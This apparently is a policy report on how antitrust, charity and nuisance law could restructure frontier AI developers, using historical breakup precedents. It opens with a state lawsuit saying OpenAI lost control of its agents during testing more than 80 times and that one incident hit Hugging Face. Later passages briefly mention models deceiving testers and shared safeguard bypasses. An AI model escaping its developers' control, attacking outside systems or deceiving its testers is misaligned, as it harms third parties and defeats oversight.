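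California says OpenAI did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack days later. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect customer data or its products.

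California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a town's air. California argues that unsafe AI testing endangers everyone who uses an internet-connected computer.

According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, they would owe $5 billion.

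A judge could order safer testing, for example, or require OpenAI to pay for repairs to the systems its agents had damaged, without changing who owns the company. The Unfair Competition Law also allows a judge to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a business or its property. But a judge would have little reason to take such a drastic step if an order about testing might work.

California's claim is the most closely connected to safety. The state does not need to prove OpenAI has a monopoly, or that changing its practices would help competitors. If it wins, it could get safer testing without dividing the staff and systems the testing depends on.

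### Suits against Alphabet, Amazon or Apple

An antitrust case about another line of business could also affect AI developers. The search decree against Google already covers the Gemini app. If a court separated Amazon's cloud business from its online store, one of Anthropic's major suppliers would change owners, and the judge would have to decide which company kept Amazon's Anthropic shares. An order against Apple could open iPhones to more AI assistants, which might help developers that compete with OpenAI.

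But the government's pending cases concern markets other than AI. The FTC accuses Amazon of illegally protecting its online store and its services for sellers. The Justice Department's case against Apple is about smartphones. A judge would probably refuse to divide an AI business that had nothing to do with the violation, much as Judge Mehta refused to make Google report its future AI investments.

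### How directly each route leads to a structural order

The following ranking depends on how closely a structural order would match the violation and how much a plaintiff would have to prove.

| Rank | Route | Possible structural order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 7 | Sale of an investor's stake, or reversal of a merger | Showing that a minority stake may harm competition |
| 2 | Charity law | Return of assets or control to the OpenAI Foundation | Both states accepted the 2025 structure |
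| 3 | Monopolization | Division of the developer | Proving monopoly power and causation |
| 4 | Suits against Alphabet, Amazon or Apple | Sale of an AI business or stake | Connecting AI to the violation |
| 5 | Consumer-protection and nuisance law | Possibly a receiver | Orders about conduct would usually be enough |

Charity law ranks above monopolization as a ground for restructuring an AI developer because the alleged wrong in a charity case is a change in who controls the assets, which a judge could simply reverse. Monopolization would rank first if the only goal were to split a developer into competing companies.

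A settlement could change this order. AT&T agreed to its breakup before the court ruled on liability, and OpenAI accepted the states' terms because it wanted to reorganize. A developer that faced several suits, or needed approval for a merger or stock listing, might agree to a restructuring that no court could have imposed.

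## Where a frontier AI developer could be divided

Whether a judge imposes a restructuring or a developer agrees to one, it requires a list of which company gets each asset. AT&T's list included everything from telephone exchanges to brooms. An AI developer's list would be different, because its most valuable asset is a set of files that both successor companies could have, and most of the computers it uses belong to someone else.

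### What a developer consists of

No judge in 1911 could have given two companies the same refinery. But two halves of an AI developer can have the same model, since copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Other parts are harder to share:

| Part | Can both successor companies have it? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Thieves have two places to steal them from |
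| Code | Yes | Each company needs engineers who understand it |
| Training data | Mostly | Outside licenses may cover only one company |
| Compute and supply contracts | No | Suppliers may have to agree to the division |
| Staff | No | They can resign |
| Product names | No | One company has to start with an unknown brand |
| Customers | No | They can switch to anyone |

A copy of the code is less useful without the people who wrote it. Anthropic, for example, has software that assigns its jobs to chips across several companies' clouds, which took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Anthropic were split, both halves could have this software, but one might have nobody who could repair it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines the limits of national AI capability, describes the leading developers'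 know-how as something "which money alone does not buy".

Training data is easier to pass on. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) explains that developers have to collect, clean and label even public data before they can use it, so a copy of the prepared data would save a new company a lot of work. Data that belongs to others is harder to transfer, because a publisher that licensed its archive to one developer may not want to license it to two, and a court has little power over a publisher that is not part of the case.

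A decree could divide customers between the two companies, but it could not make them stay. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Their freedom to leave would hurt a successor company's finances but help competition.

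Compute would be the hardest part to divide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware, so a court would mostly be dividing contracts. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations on November 10, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

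### Separating cloud computing from AI models

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe four layers of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They propose separating cloud computing from models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could then rent out computers or develop AI, but not both, and cloud companies would sell computing power to every developer, much as a utility sells electricity.

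The proposal addresses a conflict of interest like the one AT&T had when its competitor MCI needed its local lines. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud company with no models of its own would have no such reason to favor itself.

Narechania and Sitaraman use the Hepburn Act of 1906 as their precedent. The Act barred railroads, with one exception, from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so that the railroads would serve all shippers equally. The nearest precedent from a court is the set of line-of-business restrictions in the AT&T decree.

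Their main practical argument is that separation is easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But they acknowledge that a separated cloud company could still turn some customers away or charge them prohibitive prices, so they would add equal-access rules. Those rules need the kind of monitoring that separation was supposed to avoid.

The AI Now Institute suggests a broader set of options: keeping cloud companies out of the model market, making the large technology companies divest their cloud businesses entirely, and keeping model developers out of other AI markets. The last option could plausibly force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT, an application built on its models. Von Thun and Hanley, writing for the Open Markets Institute, would use structural separation "where necessary" to guarantee access to computing power.

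This division would partly follow an existing boundary. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run their cloud as a business with its own customers and accounts, although the data centers also serve the parent company's products. The line between cloud companies and developers keeps moving, which is the harder problem. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents out computing power, and Anthropic has signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of it through 2029. Anthropic has also started leasing chips in data centers that partners will build and manage for it.

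Suppose Anthropic sublet a month of spare computing capacity to a startup. A judge would have to decide whether that made Anthropic a cloud company, much as Judge Greene had to decide what counted as manufacturing under the AT&T consent decree.

Separation could also reduce competition in chips. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips, a product of its vertical integration, have challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman partly answer this concern by letting chips and cloud computing stay together if the combination proves useful, while separating both from models. Google's chip designers would still lose their close connection to DeepMind, one of their most important users. It is hard to say how much that would matter, since Google already rents its chips to Anthropic, which it does not own.

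### Separating Google DeepMind from Alphabet

Alphabet could distribute shares in a new DeepMind company to its own shareholders, as Standard Oil's parent did with its subsidiaries. But those subsidiaries were already working companies, which DeepMind no longer is. Google bought DeepMind, then a London startup, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research group, in 2023, so the old boundary that a court might have used to separate DeepMind has mostly disappeared.

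A DeepMind separated from Google would have researchers and weights but no computers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google allocates its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Google would know, but it would have a reason to understate the figure if the decree entitled DeepMind to as much compute as it had been using.

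A decree separating DeepMind from Google could require Google to supply DeepMind with computing capacity for several years. The closest precedent is Ford's duty to keep buying from the spark-plug plant it had to sell. DeepMind and Google would each depend on the other, DeepMind for data centers and Google for the Gemini models in its search engine, phones and office software.

The court would therefore have to decide what Google could do with its copy of Gemini. If Google could keep training it, Google would soon have an AI laboratory that competed with DeepMind and had far more money and compute. If Google could only use the existing version, its products would fall behind within months unless it bought newer models from DeepMind or someone else. A ban on further training would do more for DeepMind's independence, because it would give the company a large customer from the start, but it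 would be harder to defend on appeal, because it would bar Google from a market it had entered lawfully.

No prominent plaintiff has asked a court for this separation, but the AI Now Institute's proposal to ban cloud companies from the model market would require it unless Google gave up its cloud business instead.

### Ordering investors to sell their stakes

A court could order Google and Amazon to sell their Anthropic shares, or Microsoft to sell its OpenAI shares, with *du Pont* as the precedent. Such an order would follow an existing boundary exactly, because an investor's shares are already separate property. The Justice Department briefly sought one against Google in 2024. Von Thun and Hanley want governments to go further and nullify exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition.

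The stakes are now so large that selling them would be difficult. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 onward and that its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April. Anthropic's entire public offering in November was meant to raise at most $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes. Selling Amazon's shares quickly could lower the price for every other shareholder, including employees. Du Pont had ten years to dispose of its stock, and a similar period would probably solve this problem.

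The bigger weakness is that the investors would still be suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's contract is worth considerably more than its stake was in April. Google and Amazon may also provide $20 billion and $15 billion, respectively, in financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. A judge who ordered them to sell their shares would have to decide whether they could still lend, since a large lender can have as much influence as a shareholder.

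### Splitting one developer into two rivals

The most ambitious option is to split one developer into two direct competitors. Each would get a copy of the weights, code and data, and about half the staff and compute. The closest precedent is the division of American Tobacco. By contrast, Judge Jackson's plan for Microsoft would not have created two Windows companies.

An AI developer is easier to divide than a tobacco company in one respect, because each new company could receive a copy of the best model. The judges in 1911 had to decide which company got which tobacco brands. After an AI breakup, customers could choose between two nearly identical products on the first day, and the companies would have to compete on price until their next models came out.

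However, the court would have no existing boundary to follow. The same researchers and training systems support every product, so it would have to split individual teams. This option also has few advocates. Narechania and Sitaraman, like the AI Now Institute, want to separate layers of the industry rather than divide a company within one layer. Goldstein and Salib would leave the model market alone.

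Anthropic would also be hard to divide because of who controls it. Mowshowitz expects its founders to run the company indefinitely through their special share. If both successor companies copied Anthropic's charter, the same seven people would control the two, which would then have even less reason to compete than Standard Oil's successors did. The court would have to make the founders choose one company, as Jackson would have made Bill Gates do.

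### How far behind half the compute would leave each company

Suppose a court splits a leading developer evenly, and its rivals keep growing. Let *g* be the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year. A company with half the frontier's compute has what the frontier had *t* years earlier, where *g* to the power *t* equals 2. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln 2 / ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *g* at 5, so each successor company would fall about 5.2 months behind. The 90% confidence interval for *g* is 4 to 6, which gives a lag of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The lag would stay the same if the two companies then grew as fast as their rivals. If they grew only fourfold a year while the frontier grew fivefold, the lag would reach 6.8 months after one year and 8.5 months after two.

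Losing five months to gain a competitor may be a worse trade than it sounds. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company five months behind would therefore be selling something only slightly better than what customers could download. If Goldstein and Salib are right that following costs little, both companies could probably stay in business, but they might struggle to earn enough to return to the front.

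The calculation treats compute as the only thing that matters, and several other factors would change the answer.

**Algorithmic progress** would shorten the lag. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this improvement at a factor of two to six per year. If both companies kept up with it, the frontier's effective compute would grow each year by *g* times this factor. With *g* at 5, the lag would fall to between 2.4 and 3.6 months. But a company with half the researchers might also make half the discoveries, which would make the lag longer.

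**The division of customers** could matter more than the division of chips. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute splits them the same way, and a court divides it into two companies with 50 units each. If one company keeps 80% of the customers, it needs 40 units to serve them and has only 10 left for research, a fifth of what the original company had. With *g* at 5, it falls a year behind. The other company needs 10 units for customers, has 40 for research, and falls less than two months behind. The company with more customers would have more revenue to buy compute, but it would need to find a seller quickly.

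New investment could close the gap, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Funding one training run would not be the obstacle. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. But a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so each company would have to rent compute in the meantime. Anthropic says that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its longer contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

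**Duplicated fixed costs** would make catching up expensive. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Two successor companies each running the full research program would together have spent $19.4 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion in that period. Revenue and computing costs have both grown rapidly since. The successors could avoid the duplication by doing different research, but each would then have a narrower program than the original company.

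A lag of roughly two to six months is a reasonable estimate for an even split, and a badly uneven one could set a company back a year. The estimate doesn't cover whether prices would fall or whether two separate research groups would have better ideas than one. Burton's cracking process shows that they could, but nobody can quantify that benefit for the formula.

### Debts and computing commitments

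Dividing a developer's financial obligations could take longer than dividing its technology. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in obligations, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. At the end of September, before its stock offering, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Splitting these funds and the obligations evenly between two companies would have left each with about $73 billion to cover about $35 billion due in the first year.

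The danger comes later, when payments depend on revenue Anthropic has not yet earned. A breakup is supposed to lower prices, but Anthropic committed to these purchases because it expected sales to grow quickly. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts already cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. A price war between two companies selling the same product would reduce that safety margin.

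Suppliers would also object to a breakup. By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The owners of the buildings and equipment can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay. If a court split Anthropic into two smaller companies, lenders might demand higher interest or refuse to continue lending.

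The judge could reassure lenders by making both companies liable for all existing contracts. But if one failed, the other would owe its rent, which is a poor basis for competition between them. Giving each contract to only one company would make them more independent, but it would also make negotiations with suppliers harder. A workable compromise might be shared liability that shrinks each year as the companies build their own credit.

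A developer can exit some of its contracts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total at the time, was subject to conditions or termination rights. Termination rights can also hurt a developer if its supplier holds them. Either side could end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), which estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic has signed more SpaceX deals since that estimate, so the cost is probably higher now. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so it might have little reason to help a breakup go smoothly.

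### Keeping staff and finding buyers

A breakup case could last five years before employees knew which company they would work for. Researchers would have little reason to wait, because rivals would be offering them jobs throughout and California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

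That crisis was unusual, and most people would not resign over a lawsuit, but it showed how much of a developer's value depends on people whom a court cannot assign to a company. If a decree put 40 specialists in the weaker company, they could all apply to the stronger one the next day. Temporarily banning the two companies from hiring each other's employees would slow this down, but it would also limit the employees' choices to protect their employers. It would be better to offer employees shares that they receive only after staying for several years.

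Researchers who leave a developer can increase competition by starting new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. A lawsuit that drove researchers to do the same could increase competition even if the court never ordered a breakup, but it would weaken the defendant while people were still using its models.

Finding a buyer would be a problem only if the court ordered the sale of a whole business. Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune. At prices near that, the companies most able to buy an AI developer are other large technology companies, and Section 7 could block many of them. A foreign government's investment fund might have the money, but it would probably face a national-security review. Distributing shares to existing shareholders avoids both problems, so it would be more practical for DeepMind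 or for a developer split in two.

### Protecting a second copy of the weights

Two companies that hold the same weights give thieves two chances to steal them. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If two companies hold the weights and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If dividing the security team raised each company's risk to 8%, that chance would be 15.4%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a split could more than double the risk of theft.

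The options differ in how much they add to this risk. Selling investors' shares would not require new copies of the model weights. Neither would separating cloud companies from developers, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights are already stored on rented machines. Separating DeepMind from Google would create a second holder of Gemini's weights if Google kept Gemini for its own products, and splitting a developer in two would create a second holder by design.

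The shared model would become less valuable to thieves as better models appeared. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, an attacker could eventually download something about as capable for free. But by then each company would have trained newer weights of its own and would need to protect them on a smaller budget, even though the costs of guards, secure facilities and monitoring systems do not fall in proportion to a company's size.

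A judge could reduce the risk by withholding the second copy of the model until the new company passed a security test by outside experts. The copy might not need to leave the building, because both companies could rent separate, locked parts of the same data center for the first year or two. The test would need a deadline, because the new company would have to pay salaries and rent with no model to sell until it passed.

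## What earlier breakups did to research and safety

Two successor companies would have to guard their own copies of the model weights and agree on who pays for work that helps both, such as safety research. AT&T faced a similar funding problem in 1984 because it had paid centrally for Bell Laboratories and for emergency planning that the military relied on.

Telephone failures rarely kill people, so restructurings in more hazardous industries are also useful comparisons. American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to new owners, and the British government divided its national railway, though no antitrust court ordered either change.

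### Bell Labs and Bellcore

Before 1984, the local telephone companies paid AT&T a fee under license contracts, and AT&T spent part of the money on research at Bell Labs. Western Electric, the equipment maker, paid for most product development and recovered the cost through its prices. Telephone customers therefore helped pay for basic research through their monthly bills, whether or not it led to a product.

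The breakup weakened both sources of money. The decree of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended the license contracts and freed the local companies to buy equipment elsewhere. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites an estimate that Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. To ease the transition, the decree required AT&T and Bell Labs, until September 1987, to give priority to any research the local companies ordered.

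AT&T kept Bell Labs, and the seven regional companies became joint owners of a new organization, soon named Bellcore. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), an Army communications officer's account, describes a plan for AT&T to staff the organization with almost 9,000 people from Bell Labs, Western Electric and its own central departments, and for each regional company to contribute a seventh of the resources. Bellcore's work included joint research, technical standards and training, according to WordDisk.

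The regional companies could comfortably share a laboratory, Bellcore, while each had its own territory. In 1996, the year Congress opened their markets to competition, they agreed to sell it to Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. They probably saw less reason to share research once they expected to compete with one another. Also in 1996, AT&T voluntarily spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as a new company, Lucent. Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia.

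### The effect on invention

Watzinger and Schnitzer studied whether the breakup led Americans to invent more telecommunications technology. They used the Patent Office's classification, which sorts inventions into thousands of narrow groups. They counted a group as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared those 232 groups with 6,144 similar groups in which Bell had not been active.

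This method is called difference-in-differences. If patenting in two sets of technologies grows at the same rate for years and then grows faster in one, the gap is an estimate of the effect of whatever changed. Patenting in the two sets followed nearly the same path until 1982, when AT&T announced its settlement.

From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19.0% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval: 7.0% to 31.1%), or about 1,065 additional patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. About half of it came from companies that already held patents in closely related technology, which suggests that capable rivals had been waiting for a chance to sell to the local telephone companies.

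Bell's own patenting fell. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how much Bell would have patented without the breakup by using a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's patenting before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a drop of 24% from Bell's earlier level. But they filed about 16 more of the most-cited patents, an increase of 37%. The 24% figure is less certain because IBM makes up almost half of the average for total patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement, which may have changed IBM's behavior too.

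Patent counts can also rise because companies file more applications without inventing more, and the patent appeals court Congress created in 1982 may have encouraged this. Watzinger and Schnitzer also checked research spending. Among telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, it rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983. Leaving out software and data patents, where the rules had recently changed, reduced the estimated effect only to 16.1%. These checks make a real increase in invention likely.

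The inventions also became more varied. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7%, and inventors cited Bell's patents less often. Bell had sometimes suppressed ideas that threatened its business. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's management kept it secret because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded.

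Watzinger and Schnitzer applied the same method to Standard Oil and found that oil-related patents rose by 14.9% after 1911. Leon Taylor's earlier study of yearly patent totals found no clear effect. The newer study is stronger because it has a comparison group, though the boom in cars could have encouraged oil inventions more than those in the comparison group.

### Whether basic research declined

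On the day of the breakup, the New York Times warned that Bell Labs might lose research funding and shift from long-term science to short-term product development. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that scientists later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, computing's highest honor, for work at Bell Labs from 1982 to 1990. They also quote a 1989 magazine article that reported growth in AT&T's research and development budget from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988. About 10% of the Labs' budget still went to basic research.

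The budget figures are good evidence against an immediate collapse. The prizes are weaker evidence because basic research takes a long time. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui, for example, published their prize-winning discovery in 1982, when the Bell System and its old funding were still intact. Patents also miss much of basic science, since a discovery about how electrons behave may not yield a product to patent.

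The study's data end in 1990, before the later decline. In 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, withdrew from basic physics research. The 1984 breakup does not fully explain a decision made 24 years later, after AT&T had chosen to spin off Lucent and the telecommunications boom had collapsed. But the breakup removed the guaranteed income that could have protected the research in bad years. Competition would probably have eroded that income eventually even if AT&T had stayed whole.

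### The Defense Department's objections

In February 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General that control of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. He urged the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt the network. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T.

In a study that June, the Defense Department explained that one company could plan the whole network and, in an emergency, install, reroute and repair circuits from end to end. The department argued that contracts between separate companies could not replace this. It predicted "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" from a breakup.

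The military had experience to support its argument, but it was not fully independent of AT&T, which had helped prepare the study. Judge Greene also cited evidence that AT&T had drafted a 1953 letter in which an earlier Defense Secretary asked the Justice Department to drop its previous suit against the company.

The decree addressed national security and emergencies in a single sentence, which required the local companies to provide "a single point of contact" through a central organization. Greene thought the Defense Department was right to worry that the sentence did not commit any resources to this office, settle who would fund it, or define how much authority it had to give orders to the local companies.

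AT&T's reorganization plan filled most of these gaps. It put the office inside what became Bellcore, with a 24-hour national alert center that would connect to a center in each local company. In a crisis, the office could direct the local companies' staff and equipment under contracts they had signed in advance. Bellcore's owners could not withdraw the office's annual budget or cut it below what Bellcore's chief executive considered necessary. AT&T also added changes that the Defense Department requested, such as clearer authority over the local companies and the right to make them take part in exercises.

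The government also set up its own bodies, including the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the president. NSTAC lists four reasons for its creation, one of which is that the government had lost its single industry contact. Another body, a coordinating center where company and government staff worked together, opened two days after the breakup. By March 2010, 53 companies and 24 agencies relied on the center, according to NSTAC.

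The transition went reasonably well. Curry, Kraushaar and colleagues describe confused customers and limited interruptions but write that "the network remained intact". The center lasted a long time, which suggests that companies found it useful, although the kind of war the Pentagon had in mind never tested these arrangements.

Five years after the breakup, the National Research Council warned that telephone networks were becoming more vulnerable because companies were sending more traffic through fewer switches and had less reason to pay for spare capacity. In a major emergency, overloaded lines would block police and hospitals along with everyone else. The council blamed a combination of regulation, technology and competition, so its warning supports only part of the Pentagon's case against the breakup.

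### The outages of 1990 and 1991

Several large failures soon made the question more pressing. On January 15, 1990, a software error disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours. In June and July 1991, local service failed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and the Washington area. Deseret News' *Typo Disrupted Phone Service to 12 Million Last Summer* (1991) traces these failures to a typing error that DSC Communications, a supplier, made while patching its software. That September, a power failure at AT&T in New York cut off most of the city's long-distance service and delayed or canceled 1,174 flights.

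The local failures are the best evidence that dividing the Bell System made it harder to respond to problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information* reports that the FCC concluded the companies could have avoided or at least limited the failures by sharing technical information. When Bell Atlantic's network failed on June 26, important members of its operations staff had not heard about Pacific Bell's failure on June 10. The regional companies jointly owned an alert center, but the warning evidently did not reach the people who needed it.

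The economist Eli Noam (1991), in *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*, told Congress that nobody was responsible for a call from end to end. If three companies carry a call and one has an unreliable link, the other two have less reason to pay for excellent maintenance, because the call may fail anyway and customers cannot tell whose fault it was. He also thought competition was leading companies to introduce new software after less testing.

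But AT&T's own two failures happened inside a single company. As Noam pointed out, Japan and Sweden also had failures in the same type of signaling system, and neither had gone through the American breakup. The FCC's investigators found "virtually no evidence" that the American network had become less reliable overall.

Nobody had kept good enough records to settle the matter. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 18 telephone companies about failures that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) lists 1,006 of them in 1990 and 1991:

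| Cause | Outages | Customers affected (millions) | Average length (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 273 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Software | 198 | 37.0 | 2.2 |
| Cut cables | 157 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Telephone company errors | 148 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Supplier errors | 52 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Natural disasters | 45 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Other or several causes | 133 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

A single software failure accounts for 21.7 million of the 69.3 million customers. GAO had no comparable figures from before 1984, so the table cannot show whether the breakup made failures more common. The technology had also changed. In 1980 the major local companies used computers in 26% of their switching offices, and GAO expected the figure to reach 94% by 1994. Computers and fiber-optic cables let each switch and line carry far more calls, so one fault could affect many more people regardless of who owned the network.

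In February 1992, eight years after the AT&T breakup, the FCC began requiring phone companies to report any large failure within 90 minutes. It had also set up a council of industry leaders to recommend ways to prevent such failures. The failures of 1991 suggest that a similar duty to share information would have been useful from the time of the breakup.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

When many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing reactors that changed owners with reactors that did not, before and after the sales. The safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure.

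Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more electricity. A London School of Economics article about Hausman's (2014) research had a more cautious headline, that safety was no worse, but even that contradicts the critics' prediction.

A plausible reason is that safety and profit often went together. A regulated utility could usually charge customers for a reactor's costs even when it was idle. But an independent owner earned money only by selling electricity, so it had good reason to prevent faults that would shut the reactor down. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, and such accidents are too rare for a study like Hausman's to measure.

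It helped that the sales, unlike a breakup, transferred whole plants, usually with the people who ran them. Several buyers already operated other reactors and could apply what they had learned. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to license and inspect every plant.

### British Rail and the Hatfield derailment

The British government divided British Rail in the mid-1990s. Railtrack received the track and hired contractors to maintain it, while other companies ran the trains. On October 17, 2000, a rail broke beneath a fast train near Hatfield, north of London. The derailment killed four people and injured 70, according to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002).

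A rail-industry inquiry found that Railtrack had known about cracks in the line two years earlier (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*). The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet describing a draft leaked to the Financial Times, reports that the contractor, Balfour Beatty, also knew. Quarterly ultrasound tests had revealed serious damage that required immediate action, and there was a proposal to replace the track within six months.

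Railtrack and Balfour Beatty both knew about the danger at Hatfield, but neither got it fixed in time. Information was therefore not the main problem there, whereas it had been for Bell Atlantic. In 2005 a court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, £3.5 million for safety failures. By then Network Rail had begun to take maintenance back from its contractors.

The Hatfield derailment alone cannot show that dividing the railway made it more dangerous overall. British Rail also had serious accidents as a single organization, including a 1988 collision at Clapham Junction that killed 35 people after a signal-wiring error. Hatfield is better evidence that an owner and a contractor may each leave an urgent repair to the other.

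### Conditions that protected safety

Clear responsibility explains much of the difference between the nuclear and rail cases. After a sale, one company owned and operated each reactor, whereas two companies shared responsibility for the rail at Hatfield. Separating DeepMind from Google could divide responsibility in a similar way if both kept copies of Gemini. DeepMind's researchers might discover that the model could help attackers break into hospital computer systems, but have no authority to shut it off in Google's products.

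Splitting one developer into two rivals would more closely resemble the local telephone failures of 1991. Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic used faulty software from the same supplier, and the two new AI companies would start with the same weights. A trick that defeated one model's safeguards would probably work on the other. The company that discovered it might keep quiet to protect its reputation, even though its rival urgently needed to know. This risk would shrink as the companies trained different models.

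A strong safety regulator also matters, because it can set the same minimum standard for every owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close an unsafe reactor whoever owns it. By contrast, the FCC played a very limited role in network reliability before 1990, according to GAO. Having a regulator is not enough, since Britain had railway regulators when the Hatfield rail broke. No American agency licenses AI models or keeps inspectors at the companies that build them. A reactor stays much the same for years, while an AI developer may release a new model every few months. Hausman's results are therefore encouraging about new owners under close supervision, but they are a poor guide to AI developers without it.

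Bell Labs is the most useful comparison for funding. The emergency office had a budget that its owners could not withdraw, while basic research at Bell Labs came to depend on what AT&T and later owners were willing to spend. Safety research at an AI developer is in some ways more like that basic research than like the inventions that Watzinger and Schnitzer counted. A company can sell a better telephone switch, but if it discovers that its model deceives users, it mostly has an expensive problem to fix. Some safety work does pay for itself, since businesses want models they can rely on. A breakup would most threaten research on dangers that customers have not yet noticed.

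## Whether a breakup would make AI developers more careful or less

AI developers use the same money, chips and staff to build their next model and to research dangers that customers have not noticed. A breakup could make it harder or easier for them to set aside resources for that research.

A breakup could make it harder for AI developers to be careful because each successor company would need its own testing tools, security and monitoring. The few specialists who know how to catch a model deceiving its testers would have to choose between employers. Each company would also have less money to spare, which would make it harder to hold back a model that failed its tests, and one more rival could win over its customers during the delay.

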